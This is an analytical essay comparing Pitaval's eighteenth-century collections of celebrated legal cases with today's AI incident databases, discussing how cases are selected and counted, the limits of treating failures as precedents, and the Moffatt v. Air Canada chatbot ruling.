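# Collections of celebrated cases as a model for a public record of AI failures

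## What were the Causes célèbres, and what records of AI failures exist today?

A *cause célèbre* is a legal case, or by extension any event, that became famous because the public took an interest in it or quarrelled over it. François Gayot de Pitaval (1673–1743), who came from a family of magistrates in Lyon, was the first to collect such cases. He turned to the law at about fifty, after a career in the army, to support his family. He had already published several books of witticisms and riddles before he brought out the first volumes of *Causes célèbres et intéressantes, avec les jugemens qui les ont décidées* ("Famous and interesting cases, with the judgments that decided them") in 1734. The series ran to twenty volumes, two a year, and ended in 1743. According to *Une paternité incertaine*, a thesis on the collection (Leblanc-Martineau, 2021), Pitaval wanted to entertain his readers and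 teach them some law. He wrote for lawyers and for educated people outside the profession, and made a particular effort to attract women.

Most of the trials are family suits over marriages, legacies and parentage. According to Crémery's *Causes célèbres et débat public* (2017), the oldest is the trial of Joan of Arc in 1431, and the latest ruling dates from September 1741. From the eighth volume on, Pitaval added affairs of state such as the execution of Charles I of England. He also included a recent case, from 1738, in which an enslaved man won his freedom in Paris after his owner had neglected the required formalities. All the cases had already ended in a judgment. The books sold well, and Pitaval boasted in 1740 of 4,000 copies, not counting the pirated ones. Other writers then abridged the collection, continued it and, between 1772 and 1788, rewrote it in twenty-two volumes. "Pitaval"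 became a common noun for any published collection of celebrated legal cases, above all in German, where *Der neue Pitaval* ("The New Pitaval") appeared from 1842 to 1890.

Several public databases record AI failures, but no one has compiled a collection of them like Pitaval's *Causes célèbres*. The databases, which people began to build around 2019, work in quite different ways.

### What counts as an AI incident

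The people who run these databases call their cases "incidents", but their definitions differ. The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by a small American nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is "implicated". The harm may be to people, property or the environment. The archive's examples include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that leads the police to arrest an innocent person.

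"Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. "Implicated" means that the AI system need not be the only or main cause. The editors ask whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. "Near harm" covers narrow escapes in which something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as near harm, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not.

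A danger that has not yet led to any event, however, belongs in a separate category, the "issue". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) reported in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that two years after the public launch, a backlog of such issues had built up in the review queue.

The other definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, which published it in May 2024. It has two terms where the American archive has "incident" and "issue", and it draws the line between them elsewhere. In the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm must be of one of four kinds:

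- injury to people or damage to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or situation in which an AI system has not yet caused such harm but "could plausibly lead" to it.

Near misses show the difference best. Atherton and McGregor describe a person who is about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice when a bank employee intervenes. This is an incident under their rules, but under the OECD's wording it would be a hazard if the victim lost nothing, in the same category as dangers that have not yet come close to hurting anyone.

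### How a case gets in

Companies that build or run AI systems seldom have to report failures publicly, so the databases depend on what others, especially journalists, have already published.

Anyone can send a case to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Its website invites people to submit an event even if they are unsure it qualifies. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 submissions and anonymous contributors had made another 934. Most of these were news articles, and most contributors had simply come across an article and sent it in.

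A human editor then checks whether the source describes a specific event, whether an identifiable AI system helped cause it, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is good enough. According to the AI Incident Database, computer scientists and philosophers have never agreed on a definition of AI, so its editors use a set of rules that grows as new cases come in. Each event has one entry, and later articles about the event are added to it as further reports.

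Although the AI Incident Database has many contributors, one person's reading has evidently shaped a large part of the collection. Its leaderboard credits the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents, followed by anonymous contributors with 156.

The second record is AIAAIC, which stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". According to *AIAAIC Repository*, its page in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, it began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. It has since become an open, self-described public-interest resource. Here too, people rather than software compile the entries. Its scope is wider than that of the AI Incident Database because it covers algorithms and automation generally, and controversies as well as incidents. A public row over a system can apparently be reason enough for an entry, which brings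 AIAAIC closer than the other two records to the old idea of a cause célèbre, where a case qualifies partly because it is famous.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor works almost entirely by machine. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same happening into clusters. The monitor takes the clusters tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day, and passes them through a series of steps:

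1. A small language model reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that seem to have nothing to do with incidents or hazards.
2. A larger model sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and if most of them point to a different label from the one the cluster received, the cluster changes label.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm and the country, using three articles from different outlets.
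5. The software looks up the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new one belongs with any of them.

The OECD has worked this way since November 2024 and has been applying the same method to older entries. None of the steps it describes includes a human editor. It does not check the articles for accuracy, and it accepts that the monitor probably captures only a subset of what happens.

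### Why the totals differ

The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). By the spring of 2026 it held 1,460, while the OECD monitor then contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Taken at face value, the OECD had found about six times as many incidents as the database's volunteers and editors, even though the OECD's definition of an incident excludes near misses.

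Part of the gap may well be real, since software that scans the world's news every day will pick up events that no volunteer reads about. But much of it comes from differences in how the two records count incidents. In the AI Incident Database, a lawsuit or official investigation that follows an accident is normally one more report on the same incident. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Press coverage of a serious failure can go on for years.

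The monitor also picks up many composite narratives, which are news stories about a pattern or trend recorded as if they were single events. An article on the general tendency of chatbots to give dangerous advice is one example. Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed composite narratives and duplicates. The same procedure reduced the eight entries for 2024 to one.

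The AI Incident Database has a milder form of the problem, which can skew the numbers in the opposite direction. It had twelve entries for 2025 that matched the same question, and a language model estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of that estimate came from two entries, one based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. Because an entry may represent a single death or many thousands of conversations, the number of entries does not measure the amount of harm.

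In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to combine the three records into a single list. They needed the list to study whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. They first used a language model to remove every OECD event in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. They then grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, and used the model to identify which of these described the same incident. The final list has 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 come from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together, and 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

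The combined total from three databases, with several more months of news, was slightly smaller than the OECD monitor's total alone in the spring. Even 9,001 may be too high as a count of distinct recorded events, because the model was told to keep two records separate when it was unsure whether they matched. The reason for this rule was that a wrong match erases an incident, while a missed one leaves a duplicate. But the figure is certainly far too low as a count of all the harm that AI systems have done. It also depends on rules that Allmendinger and colleagues set out openly, and other reasonable rules would give a different figure.

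### Registers and curated collections

Despite their differences, the three databases are all registers, meaning records that try to list every case meeting a written definition. The founders of the AI Incident Database took aviation as their model, where investigators study accidents systematically to prevent them from happening again. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because of this practice.

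Pitaval's volumes are a curated collection, meaning a record whose editor picks a few cases for what they teach and writes about each at length. Researchers such as Allmendinger and colleagues also call the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC "curated", but they mean that people decide what goes in. An editor at the AI Incident Database accepts a case because it fits the rules, whether or not it is interesting or instructive.

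The two types differ in what a missing case means. If a robotaxi injures someone and the AI Incident Database has no entry, the database has a gap that its editors would like filled. If Pitaval left out a trial, he had made an editorial choice, and a reader could object only to his taste. This difference matters to anyone who later uses the record as evidence. Leblanc-Martineau points out that Pitaval did not choose his cases to give a complete picture of the case law, and that he reworked the court papers heavily. She therefore objects to historians who have used his volumes as an ordinary source on French family law. A badly incomplete register can be misused in the same way, but its incompleteness is a fault that its editors can try to reduce.

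The two types also differ in how much detail they give about each case. An incident's description in the AI Incident Database is usually one paragraph of about 500 characters, with the source articles attached. Pitaval devoted 164 pages of his first volume to the Saint-Géran affair, in which a mother fought to have a stolen child recognised as her own. Nobody could write up 9,001 incidents at that length, and few people would read them. An editor who wants depth therefore has to leave out nearly all the cases, and needs some reason for choosing the ones to include.

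The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definitions. A register that relies on news reports starts from cases that journalists have already selected, and journalists, like Pitaval, need to please their readers. Some of the selection that a register is supposed to avoid therefore happens before its editors or software see any cases.

Nobody appears to be compiling a Pitaval of AI failures, or to have proposed one under that name. This report compares an old and well-studied way of choosing and telling cases with today's databases purely for analysis, to work out what a small collection of AI failures, chosen for their lessons, would add and where it would mislead.

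## How did Gayot de Pitaval choose and write up his cases?

Pitaval explained in ten prefaces what he looked for in a case, what he cut and why he thought his critics were wrong. Each preface opens an odd-numbered volume of the *Causes célèbres* and introduces that year's pair of volumes. He was also selling books, so the prefaces are not neutral evidence. Leblanc-Martineau checked them against the entries in all twenty volumes and found that Pitaval controlled his readers' opinions far more than the prefaces suggest.

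### Which cases he took

Pitaval wrote that he could use only "curious and celebrated" cases, ones that would appeal to everybody. A curious case had a surprising but true story. In his first preface he promised trials that combined truth with the marvellous.

Pitaval also needed documents, because French courts of the time worked behind closed doors and anyone retelling a trial depended on what the lawyers had written. He acknowledged that his choice was limited to the papers he could get. Some came from colleagues, and in the first volume he thanked three of them, Terrasson, Blinière and Sylvain, for their briefs and told readers where to buy a treatise that Sylvain had just published. Other lawyers were reluctant, including the advocate general Daguesseau, whose "modesty" Pitaval regretted he could not overcome. He took the rest from printed collections of pleadings, legal periodicals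 such as the *Journal du Palais*, history books, and the *histoires tragiques*, an older genre of true and bloody stories with a moral.

He was therefore choosing among quarrels that other people had already written up, much as the AI databases can list only failures that somebody has already published. Readers also could not easily check his accounts, because he did not always name his sources. The Sfrondate affair, an Italian dispute over a child's paternity, fills the first 180 pages of his seventeenth volume. In 1742 the critic Desfontaines printed a letter from Turin with evidence that the whole case was invented. Pitaval answered other criticisms in his prefaces, but he never answered this one.

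Despite the collection's title, a case did not have to be famous to be included. The preface to the eleventh volume shows that Gayot de Pitaval's reasons for choosing a case varied with the reader he had in mind. He chose the story of Don Carlos, the heir to the Spanish throne whose father condemned him to death, to please curious readers outside the law. He conceded that a dispute over the entailed estate of Rye was abstract and thorny, but included it because the law reporters, who published court decisions for practitioners, had not yet dealt with the point. He included a suit to escape monastic vows and a case about a forbidden marriage because, he said, the public needed instruction in such things.

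Crémery notes that Pitaval preferred offenders of high birth, and women, such as Madame Tiquet, who tried to have her husband murdered, and the Marquise de Brinvilliers, a poisoner. He did not choose cases for their fame alone, and did not favour sensational news stories or notorious criminals such as the robber Cartouche.

The collection could also make an old case famous again. In the sixth volume, Pitaval reprinted the papers of a lawsuit between the poet Rousseau and a man named Saurin, who had left the Protestant church. They included a brief in which Saurin abused Calvin and the Reformation. An Amsterdam journal complained in 1741 that people had been starting to forget Saurin. It wrote that the brief was the sort of pamphlet that normally disappears within weeks, but now everyone owned a copy. Anybody who edits a collection of notable failures can likewise bring renewed attention to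 the people and companies in it, whatever the reason for choosing the case.

### The parts of an entry

Most entries follow the same order, and a good example is the suit to escape monastic vows.

Pitaval starts with a heading of a page or more that presents the quarrel as an instance of a wider social problem. In one case, the plaintiff wanted to leave a religious order that his parents had made him join. Before giving any facts, Pitaval deplores the fate of children who are "forced victims of the avarice and hatred of parents" and tells the reader that this man is one of them. This turns one family's lawsuit into a dispute about parental authority, on which any reader may have an opinion. He likewise introduces the case of a financier who had spent a fortune on an unfaithful mistress from the Opera by saying that it can serve as a sermon against foolish passions.

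The history of the case comes next. Pitaval wrote it himself and gave two reasons for adding it. Lawyers exaggerate some facts and play down others, and he wanted to restore the exact truth. Each side also leaves out things that the other mentions, so he joined the scattered details into one story. In the suit over the vows, however, he gave only the son's version of events. He merely remarked that one should tone down the description of the father a little, since the son's side had exaggerated it to win over the judges.

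The pleadings of the two sides follow. Where he could get it, Pitaval added the speech of the advocate general, a royal lawyer who advised the judges. He gave this speech special weight because the advocate general did not act for either party. If several courts had heard the case, he used the pleadings from the highest one to avoid repetition. He removed most of the procedural detail, which he thought would put off lay readers, but said he kept every legal argument and every authority cited, for the sake of the lawyers.

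After the pleadings he printed the judgment, which he said he reproduced word for word with all its formalities. He put less trust in stories that had come down without a judgment. Pitaval usually had a ruling to print, but an editor of AI failures often would not. An entry in the AI Incident Database, for example, may rest on allegations alone.

In the observations that follow, Gayot explained the ruling or disputed it. He wrote that similar suits can end differently because the smallest difference in the facts can make a great difference in law, so he tried to explain what had persuaded the judges. Sometimes he disagreed with the winner. When a court annulled the marriage of the Countess of Bossu, he accepted that the judges had reasons of state but said these did not excuse her husband, the Duke of Guise, who he thought should have made the marriage valid.

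The entry ends with other material Pitaval thought the reader might like. Leblanc-Martineau lists treatises, similar rulings, royal declarations, jokes, literary criticism, a funeral oration and practical advice. One adultery case closes with an essay on how a husband can cure his wife of flirting. After recounting the trial of a girl accused of witchcraft, he argued that most supposed magic has natural causes, and after the trial of Charles I he denied that a parliament or a people may execute its king. He ended his account of a suit over a gift to a mistress with reflections comparing going to law with gambling, which he had already published in one of his joke books.

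### The reader as judge

Pitaval meant this odd mixture for both lawyers and lay readers. Young lawyers learned their trade mainly by practice, and the pleadings gave them models to copy. He recommended particular speeches and advised them on fees, eloquence and whether to defend a client they knew to be in the wrong. His lay readers, who had to be well-off to afford the volumes, had no other easy way to see how a court reached its decisions. Introducing one difficult inheritance dispute, he assured them that with moderate effort they would know as much about the matter as the lawyers.

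He also wanted these readers to judge the cases for themselves. In the last volume, he explained that he printed the arguments on both sides so that readers could reach their own decision and then consider whether the court had been right. This was bold in a monarchy with secret trials. Pitaval hedged by saying that a private person does not judge like a magistrate, who has to weigh rules and conjectures.

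Gayot de Pitaval attached letters from anonymous ladies to four of the cases. One discusses an impostor whom one court had condemned and another had cleared. The lady writes that if there is only one truth, one of the two courts must have missed it. In another letter, the writer objects to the rule that a lawyer may not "divide" a confession, that is, rely on the useful parts and reject the rest. She asks whether the law courts are then a refuge for lies. Leblanc-Martineau suspects that Gayot de Pitaval may have written the letters himself, as a literary device for criticising the courts without doing so in his own name.

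The offer was sincere up to a point, but the reader was judging from material that Pitaval had prepared. He had already settled the facts in his history of the case. He shortened the briefs he thought well written and rewrote the bad ones, so one side's argument could appear in its lawyer's words and the other's in Pitaval's. Rewriting a poor brief may have made the contest fairer, since a party with a clumsy lawyer had its case put better in the book than in court. But the reader was then no longer seeing the arguments the judges had considered.

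Some of his cuts depended on the result. In one dispute over a marriage, he left out several arguments that he found more subtle than solid, explaining that they would only tire the reader now that the court had ruled. Anyone who wanted to know whether the court had ruled correctly might have wanted those arguments. In an adultery case, he softened the pleadings because the wife, in defending herself, had portrayed her husband too harshly. Pitaval disclosed these changes, but readers had no way to discover any others.

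Occasionally he gave his verdict before the evidence. In the case of Urbain Grandier, a priest condemned to be burned alive for sorcery, Pitaval used the heading to reject the judgment. He insisted that he meant no offence to the Church, which accepted that demonic possession occurs. Few people today would disagree with him, but a reader told first that the court killed an innocent man will not read the prosecution's case with an open mind.

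The case of Gabrielle Perreau shows how far Pitaval could go in taking a side. Perreau had borne three children after a court convicted her of adultery, and the question was whether the law should still presume that her husband was their father. Pitaval placed his own observations just before the judgment, where the advocate general's opinion would normally stand, and in them he repeated the arguments of the husband's lawyer. The court's 1701 ruling largely matched his view. It confirmed her conviction and named her lover, the writer Eustache Le Noble, as the father. But the judges gave her dowry to the couple's daughter instead of the husband, because he had given his permission for the affair. Pitaval acknowledged this reason but excused the husband by saying that he had only been joking.

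Even here he included a view that went further than either side's. In a letter printed after the judgment, an army officer proposes giving up the presumption altogether for children born during a wife's adultery. They would have a "doubtful" status, and the husband and the lover would share the cost of raising them. In four other suits over parentage, Pitaval left his readers unsure who was telling the truth. Leblanc-Martineau concludes that he alternated from case to case between letting readers judge for themselves and steering them closely.

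Pitaval decided what had happened and told it as a story. Entries in the AI Incident Database, by contrast, are dull, but the attached articles let a reader see where each claim comes from. Pitaval's method is more readable and probably teaches more, but it requires readers to trust the editor, and his own papers are a reason to be cautious about doing so.

### His own stake in the selection

Pitaval was a practising lawyer, and he printed four of his own briefs from suits over filiation, meaning the legal tie between a child and its parents. He did not win any of the four:

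- One suit, in which two mothers claimed the same girl, came to nothing after somebody abducted the child.
- He lost the case of Marie Moronvalle, and blamed the adviser who had handled it in the lower court. She had needed a defender who understood such questions, he wrote, evidently meaning himself.
- He lost another for parents who had disowned a child.
- In the last, he withdrew and a better-known lawyer, Cochin, took over. The court then recognised the client as legitimate.

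When Gayot de Pitaval introduced the brief for the disowning parents, he said he would say nothing good or bad about it and would leave the reader completely free to judge. But he printed it without the opponent's papers, so the reader had only one side of the case to judge from.

Pitaval had acted both for children and for parents who rejected them, so he was not promoting one side in such disputes. He was interested in the subject, claimed some expertise in it, and had the papers to hand, which probably helps to explain why the collection contains so many disputes over civil status (whose child someone is, and whether the child is legitimate). Leblanc-Martineau reports figures by the historian Hans-Jürgen Lüsebrink that put these disputes at 18.75% of Pitaval's cases, compared with 10.2% in the collections of 1773–1789. Her own count for Pitaval is 16.8% of 107 cases. The later fall may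 also reflect a change in what people went to court about, and these figures cannot separate the two explanations.

Pitaval also wanted to make fashionable readers like the law and lawyers. French lawyers had been losing social standing, and he looked back wistfully to a time when the bar had led to high office. In his collection he praised lawyers' eloquence, defended their strikes and suggested that the Académie française should elect more of them.

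Leblanc-Martineau also gives enough information about real courts to show how unusual Gayot de Pitaval's selection was. The table compares her figures for the collection, and one of Lüsebrink's, with figures she cites from historians of local courts.

| | *Causes célèbres* | Courts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a woman in a main role | 68% | 29% and 32% of cases involved women (two Norman courts, 1730 and 1727) |
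| Women among the accused | 5 of 8 murder cases have a woman as suspect or accused | 13% of the accused in all criminal cases (Vaucouleurs, 17th and 18th centuries) |
| Civil suits | 47% | 85–90% (Norman courts, 1680–1745) |

The comparison is rough because these were local courts, while Pitaval preferred cases that had reached the highest courts, and because the line between civil and criminal matters was not always clear. But such large differences are unlikely to be an accident of the samples. A historian who relied on the collection to understand French justice would believe that women appeared in most trials and committed most murders, and would greatly underestimate the number of ordinary civil suits. Pitaval knew that stories about women held the attention of the female readers he hoped to attract. After one tale of a wife who outwits her husband, he wrote that ladies with jealous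 husbands were certain to enjoy it.

Gayot de Pitaval never promised a representative sample, so none of this makes him a bad editor. But his volumes contain no warning that the cases are unrepresentative, and anyone who compiles AI failures the same way should expect readers to draw conclusions about how common each kind of failure is.

### What readers thought of it

The collection was popular with the public. The figure of 4,000 copies is Pitaval's own, but the *Journal des Sçavants* also reported in 1734 that the first two volumes were selling fast, and by 1743 another journal described the work as so successful that there was no point in recommending it again.

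The best-known objection to Pitaval is that he "has profaned our science" by trying to make it common. An honorary lawyer makes this complaint in a letter that describes a conversation among five people. A marquise in the same conversation says that she has read the book from end to end without distaste, and that she has no patience with scholars who cannot make their learning familiar. As Crémery points out, the letter appeared in Pitaval's own 1735 reprint of his first volume. It therefore shows how he wanted his critics to sound. It is harder to know whether many lawyers shared the objection, but some evidently found the volumes useful, because Denisart's handbook of case law refers readers to them for certain documents.

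His real critics complained more about him than about his subject. The novelist Abbé Prévost, who ran a literary periodical, approved of the plan to make the law clearer, but found Pitaval long-winded and was tired of his jokes, verses and ladies' letters. He claimed that many readers, including women, wanted a precise statement of the question, both sides' arguments, the decision and the reasons for it, with much less of Pitaval himself. The critics Goujet and Desfontaines made similar complaints. Pitaval replied that he was writing for the fashionable world as well as for lawyers, and that his critics did not understand what ladies enjoyed.

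Prévost's recipe resembles an entry in a modern database, though a longer one. It might have produced a better law book, but perhaps fewer people would have finished it. Tastes later changed. By 1867 the French encyclopedist Pierre Larousse thought that Pitaval had written for lawyers rather than the general public, and called his volumes more serious and instructive than truly amusing.

### What his successors selected

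Later editors kept Pitaval's title but chose and wrote up cases differently. Nicolas-Toussaint Des Essarts, who began a new series in 1773, wanted recent cases because he thought readers would learn more from the misfortunes of people of their own century and condition. François Richer, who rewrote Pitaval's collection, withheld the outcome of each case until the judgment, which gave readers a fairer chance to judge the case themselves than Pitaval's headings had.

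Eduard Hitzig, a Berlin judge, and Wilhelm Häring, a popular historical novelist who wrote as Willibald Alexis, founded the largest German successor, *Der neue Pitaval*, in 1842. Anton Vollert, a jurist and friend of Alexis, took over as editor in 1862. The series ran until 1890, and Herget and Weitin (2025) report in *Law as a Narrative Source* that it reached sixty volumes and 570 cases. They have published the whole text as a searchable digital corpus of about 6.26 million words and other tokens.

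The editors, Hitzig and Alexis, kept little of the French *Causes célèbres* except its aim of instructing specialists while entertaining everyone else. They took only about 4% of their cases from it, according to Weitin and Herget's *Zwischen Recht und Literatur* (2025). They thought that the lawyers' rhetoric and the disputes over jurisdiction had obscured the stories, so that even jurists found them hard to read. In their own collection, they promised crimes from all countries and a lively account of the deed and its motives.

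Der neue Pitaval had the same trouble obtaining case records as Gayot de Pitaval. Alexis, who wrote nearly all the early cases, relied on the international contacts of the publisher, Brockhaus. The surviving records were often too thin for a proper discussion of the evidence, so he emphasized historical background instead. Vollert got more material by recruiting judges, prosecutors and advocates, and he boasted that someone close to the matter described every important trial of the day.

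Earlier scholars had studied only about 3% of the cases closely. To find out what the other 97% were about, Weitin and Herget used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words which tend to occur in the same texts. They set the program to find 100 groups, repeated this with a second model, and relied only on the groups that appeared in both.

Murder is the crime that the collection discusses most, from beginning to end. Vollert told the writer Theodor Fontane that Alexis had a special interest in murder stories, and that "the bloodier the matter was" the more he liked it. The largest set of word groups concerns investigation and evidence, and the second largest concerns crimes. Motives, which the editors had promised to explain, hardly show up as a subject. The method may partly explain this, since writers describe motives in more varied language than corpses or witnesses,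 but an editor's stated aims are also a poor guide to what is in the volumes.

Pitaval's biggest groups of civil cases were about parentage, inheritance and marriage, and Leblanc-Martineau counted only eight murder cases in the whole work. The German editors kept his name but gave their readers mainly violent crime. The format has no general rule of selection, so a "Pitaval" of AI failures could be mostly about deaths, discrimination or embarrassed companies, depending on its editor. Weitin and Herget compared the German collection with fiction of the period, not with court records, so their results do not show how much more often murder appeared in the books than in the courts.

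The German editors had a political interest in their cases too. In their collection, discussion of public trials and of politics increased together until the late 1840s, when Germans were arguing about both criminal procedure and revolution. It then declined, and recovered after the early 1860s. The editors said they took no side on reform, but they sometimes used a case to support an argument. *The Construction of Crime* describes their use of the affair of the Marquis de la Pivardière, in which there were complaints that the court had manipulated the maids' testimony. Pitaval had told it as a warning to observe the formalities, but the German editors used it to condemn inquisitorial trials altogether.

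Poisoning was the only crime for which the program found two separate groups of words. The second volume presented four women poisoners side by side, starting with Pitaval's Marquise de Brinvilliers. But Weitin and Herget found that, of the collection's fifty poisoning cases, men had committed 24, women 20, and men and women together six.

The editors chose slightly more cases with male poisoners than with female ones, but their language linked the crime more closely to women. A second program, which measures how similar the contexts of two words are, rated the German word for murder by poison as closer to the word for a female criminal than to the word for a male one. That result is fragile, because it disappeared when Weitin and Herget used a different pair of words for "offender". But a simple count supports it. The word for poison murder is missing from eight of the 24 stories about men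 and from only three of those about women.

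## Can an AI failure serve as a precedent?

A precedent is an earlier decision that people treat as a reason to decide a similar case the same way. People use the idea loosely when they complain that a company should have learned from another's accident, but courts use it strictly, and their practice shows what an account of an AI failure usually lacks.

### How precedent works in law

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a court must follow certain earlier decisions even if it thinks they were wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, this differs from how individuals normally decide things, since a person who doubts an old decision reconsiders it.

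Whether a decision is binding depends mainly on the rank of the court. A higher court's decisions bind the courts below it, so American federal trial judges must follow the court of appeals for their region. Most appeal courts must also follow their own earlier decisions, though they have some power to overrule them. A decision that does not bind a judge may still be persuasive, for example because the earlier court heard good arguments and had time to consider them.

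Most cases create no precedent, because the parties agree about the law and disagree only about what happened. When the law is in dispute, a common-law judgment normally has five parts: the facts, the legal question, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the result. The ruling, or *ratio decidendi*, binds later courts, but the judge's other remarks, called *obiter dicta*, do not.

It can be hard to tell how general a ruling is. In a famous British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held that the manufacturer could be liable to her even though she had no contract with it. That ruling might cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Lawyers look for the answer in the judge's reasoning but do not always find it there.

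A later court can also avoid a precedent by distinguishing it, that is, by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives away property, and a court orders the recipient, who paid nothing for it, to give it back. In the next case the recipient also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. The second court may let that person keep it. To do so, the court must state a narrower rule that still fits the result of the first case, and it may not rely on a fact that was also present in that case. Even a low court can distinguish a decision of the highest court in this way.

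Philosophers disagree about what in an earlier decision binds a later court. Some think it is a rule, and others think it is the principles behind the decision. A third view is that later courts must accept that the first court correctly weighed all the facts before it. This view best explains why judges recite many facts that their rulings never mention, since a later court needs those facts to judge whether a difference between the cases matters.

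Using an AI failure as a precedent depends on some standard of likeness. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, points out that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is almost empty without one. For example, two cases in which chatbots give customers wrong advice may be alike for deciding who should pay but quite different in what caused the error.

### What law reporters and Pitaval looked for

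Law reporters publish decisions that lawyers can use in later cases, so they look for a new or disputed point of law. They may give many pages to a dull quarrel over an inheritance and leave out a horrible murder because the law on it is settled. An editor of causes célèbres would normally choose the murder. Pitaval sometimes chose a case for its point of law, as with the dispute over the Rye estate, but he mostly wanted cases that would interest everybody.

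In France the link between judgments and rules was also weaker. The official French view today is that courts apply the law and do not make it. The encyclopedia gives the example of civil wrongs, where judges must cite one of five short articles of the Civil Code. Lawyers rely on a huge body of decisions interpreting those articles, but the judgments do not mention earlier cases.

French royal courts in Pitaval's time disclosed even less. They did not have to give reasons for their judgments and usually did not. French courts had no general duty to give reasons until 1790, during the Revolution. Pitaval could therefore print a judgment word for word and still not know why the judges had reached it. He had the facts, both sides' arguments and the result, but in his observations he had to work out the ruling and the reasoning himself.

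This gave him much freedom, as his cases on disowned children show. French law presumed that a married woman's husband was the father of her children, and the lesson Pitaval drew from this presumption depended on whom he blamed. Leblanc-Martineau found that he defended it when a jealous husband had rejected a child, but wrote about its limits and how far it could depart from biological fact when an unfaithful wife had hidden the child's birth.

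### A failure without a judgment

An editor of AI failures usually has less to work with than Pitaval did. A judgment has five parts, but a typical incident has only a disputed version of the facts and perhaps an outcome, such as an apology or the withdrawal of a product. Nobody has decided what question the incident raised or what the answer is.

Suppose a customer complains online that an airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about refunds, and the airline replies that the correct policy was one click away. One editor might conclude that customers should check a chatbot's answers, another that airlines should honour what their chatbots promise, and a third that companies should not use chatbots for questions about money. All three lessons fit the facts. An editor who prints one of them is judging the dispute as well as reporting it, without having heard either side.

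The AI Incident Database largely avoids the problem by recording allegations and not ruling on them. A collection of cases chosen for their lessons cannot do that. Its editor can, however, look for somebody else's findings to rely on:

- **A court ruling** settles the facts that the parties disputed, applies a rule to them and, in common-law countries, gives reasons. But the court answers only the question that the parties bring, using the evidence they choose to provide.
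- **An accident investigation** is the best source on causes. The investigators can examine the equipment and recommend changes, as they did after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. They do not decide who should pay, and American law bars the use of the federal transport investigators' reports as evidence in a suit for damages.
- **A regulator's decision** can establish that a company broke a particular rule, often with the help of documents that the regulator forced it to hand over. It is little use where no rule covers the harm, and a company that settles may admit nothing.
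- **A company's own analysis** may be the only source for technical facts such as which version of a system was running and what its logs recorded. The company decides what to publish, though, so its admissions deserve more trust than its excuses.

None of these findings can fully replace the others. A court may order compensation without learning how a system works, and even an engineer's perfect explanation of the fault may not show that anyone was to blame. An editor should therefore tell readers which finding supports each part of the lesson. Two famous rulings show that a court may have decided only a small part of the lesson people draw from a case.

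### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

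Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied well within the 90 days, and spent months writing to the airline. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still refused the refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided mostly in Moffatt's favour. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong with five elements under Canadian law. The airline must have owed Moffatt a duty of care, made an untrue or misleading statement, and made it negligently. Moffatt must have reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found all five, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees. (The amount should apparently have been $670.88, since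 there are two small mistakes of addition in the decision.)

The rule is that a company must take reasonable care to give its customers accurate information, whether on an ordinary web page or through a chatbot. Customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. As with the snail in the bottle, one can ask how general the rule is. The answer here is fairly clear, because Rivers treated the chatbot as just another part of the website, so the ruling hardly depends on AI.

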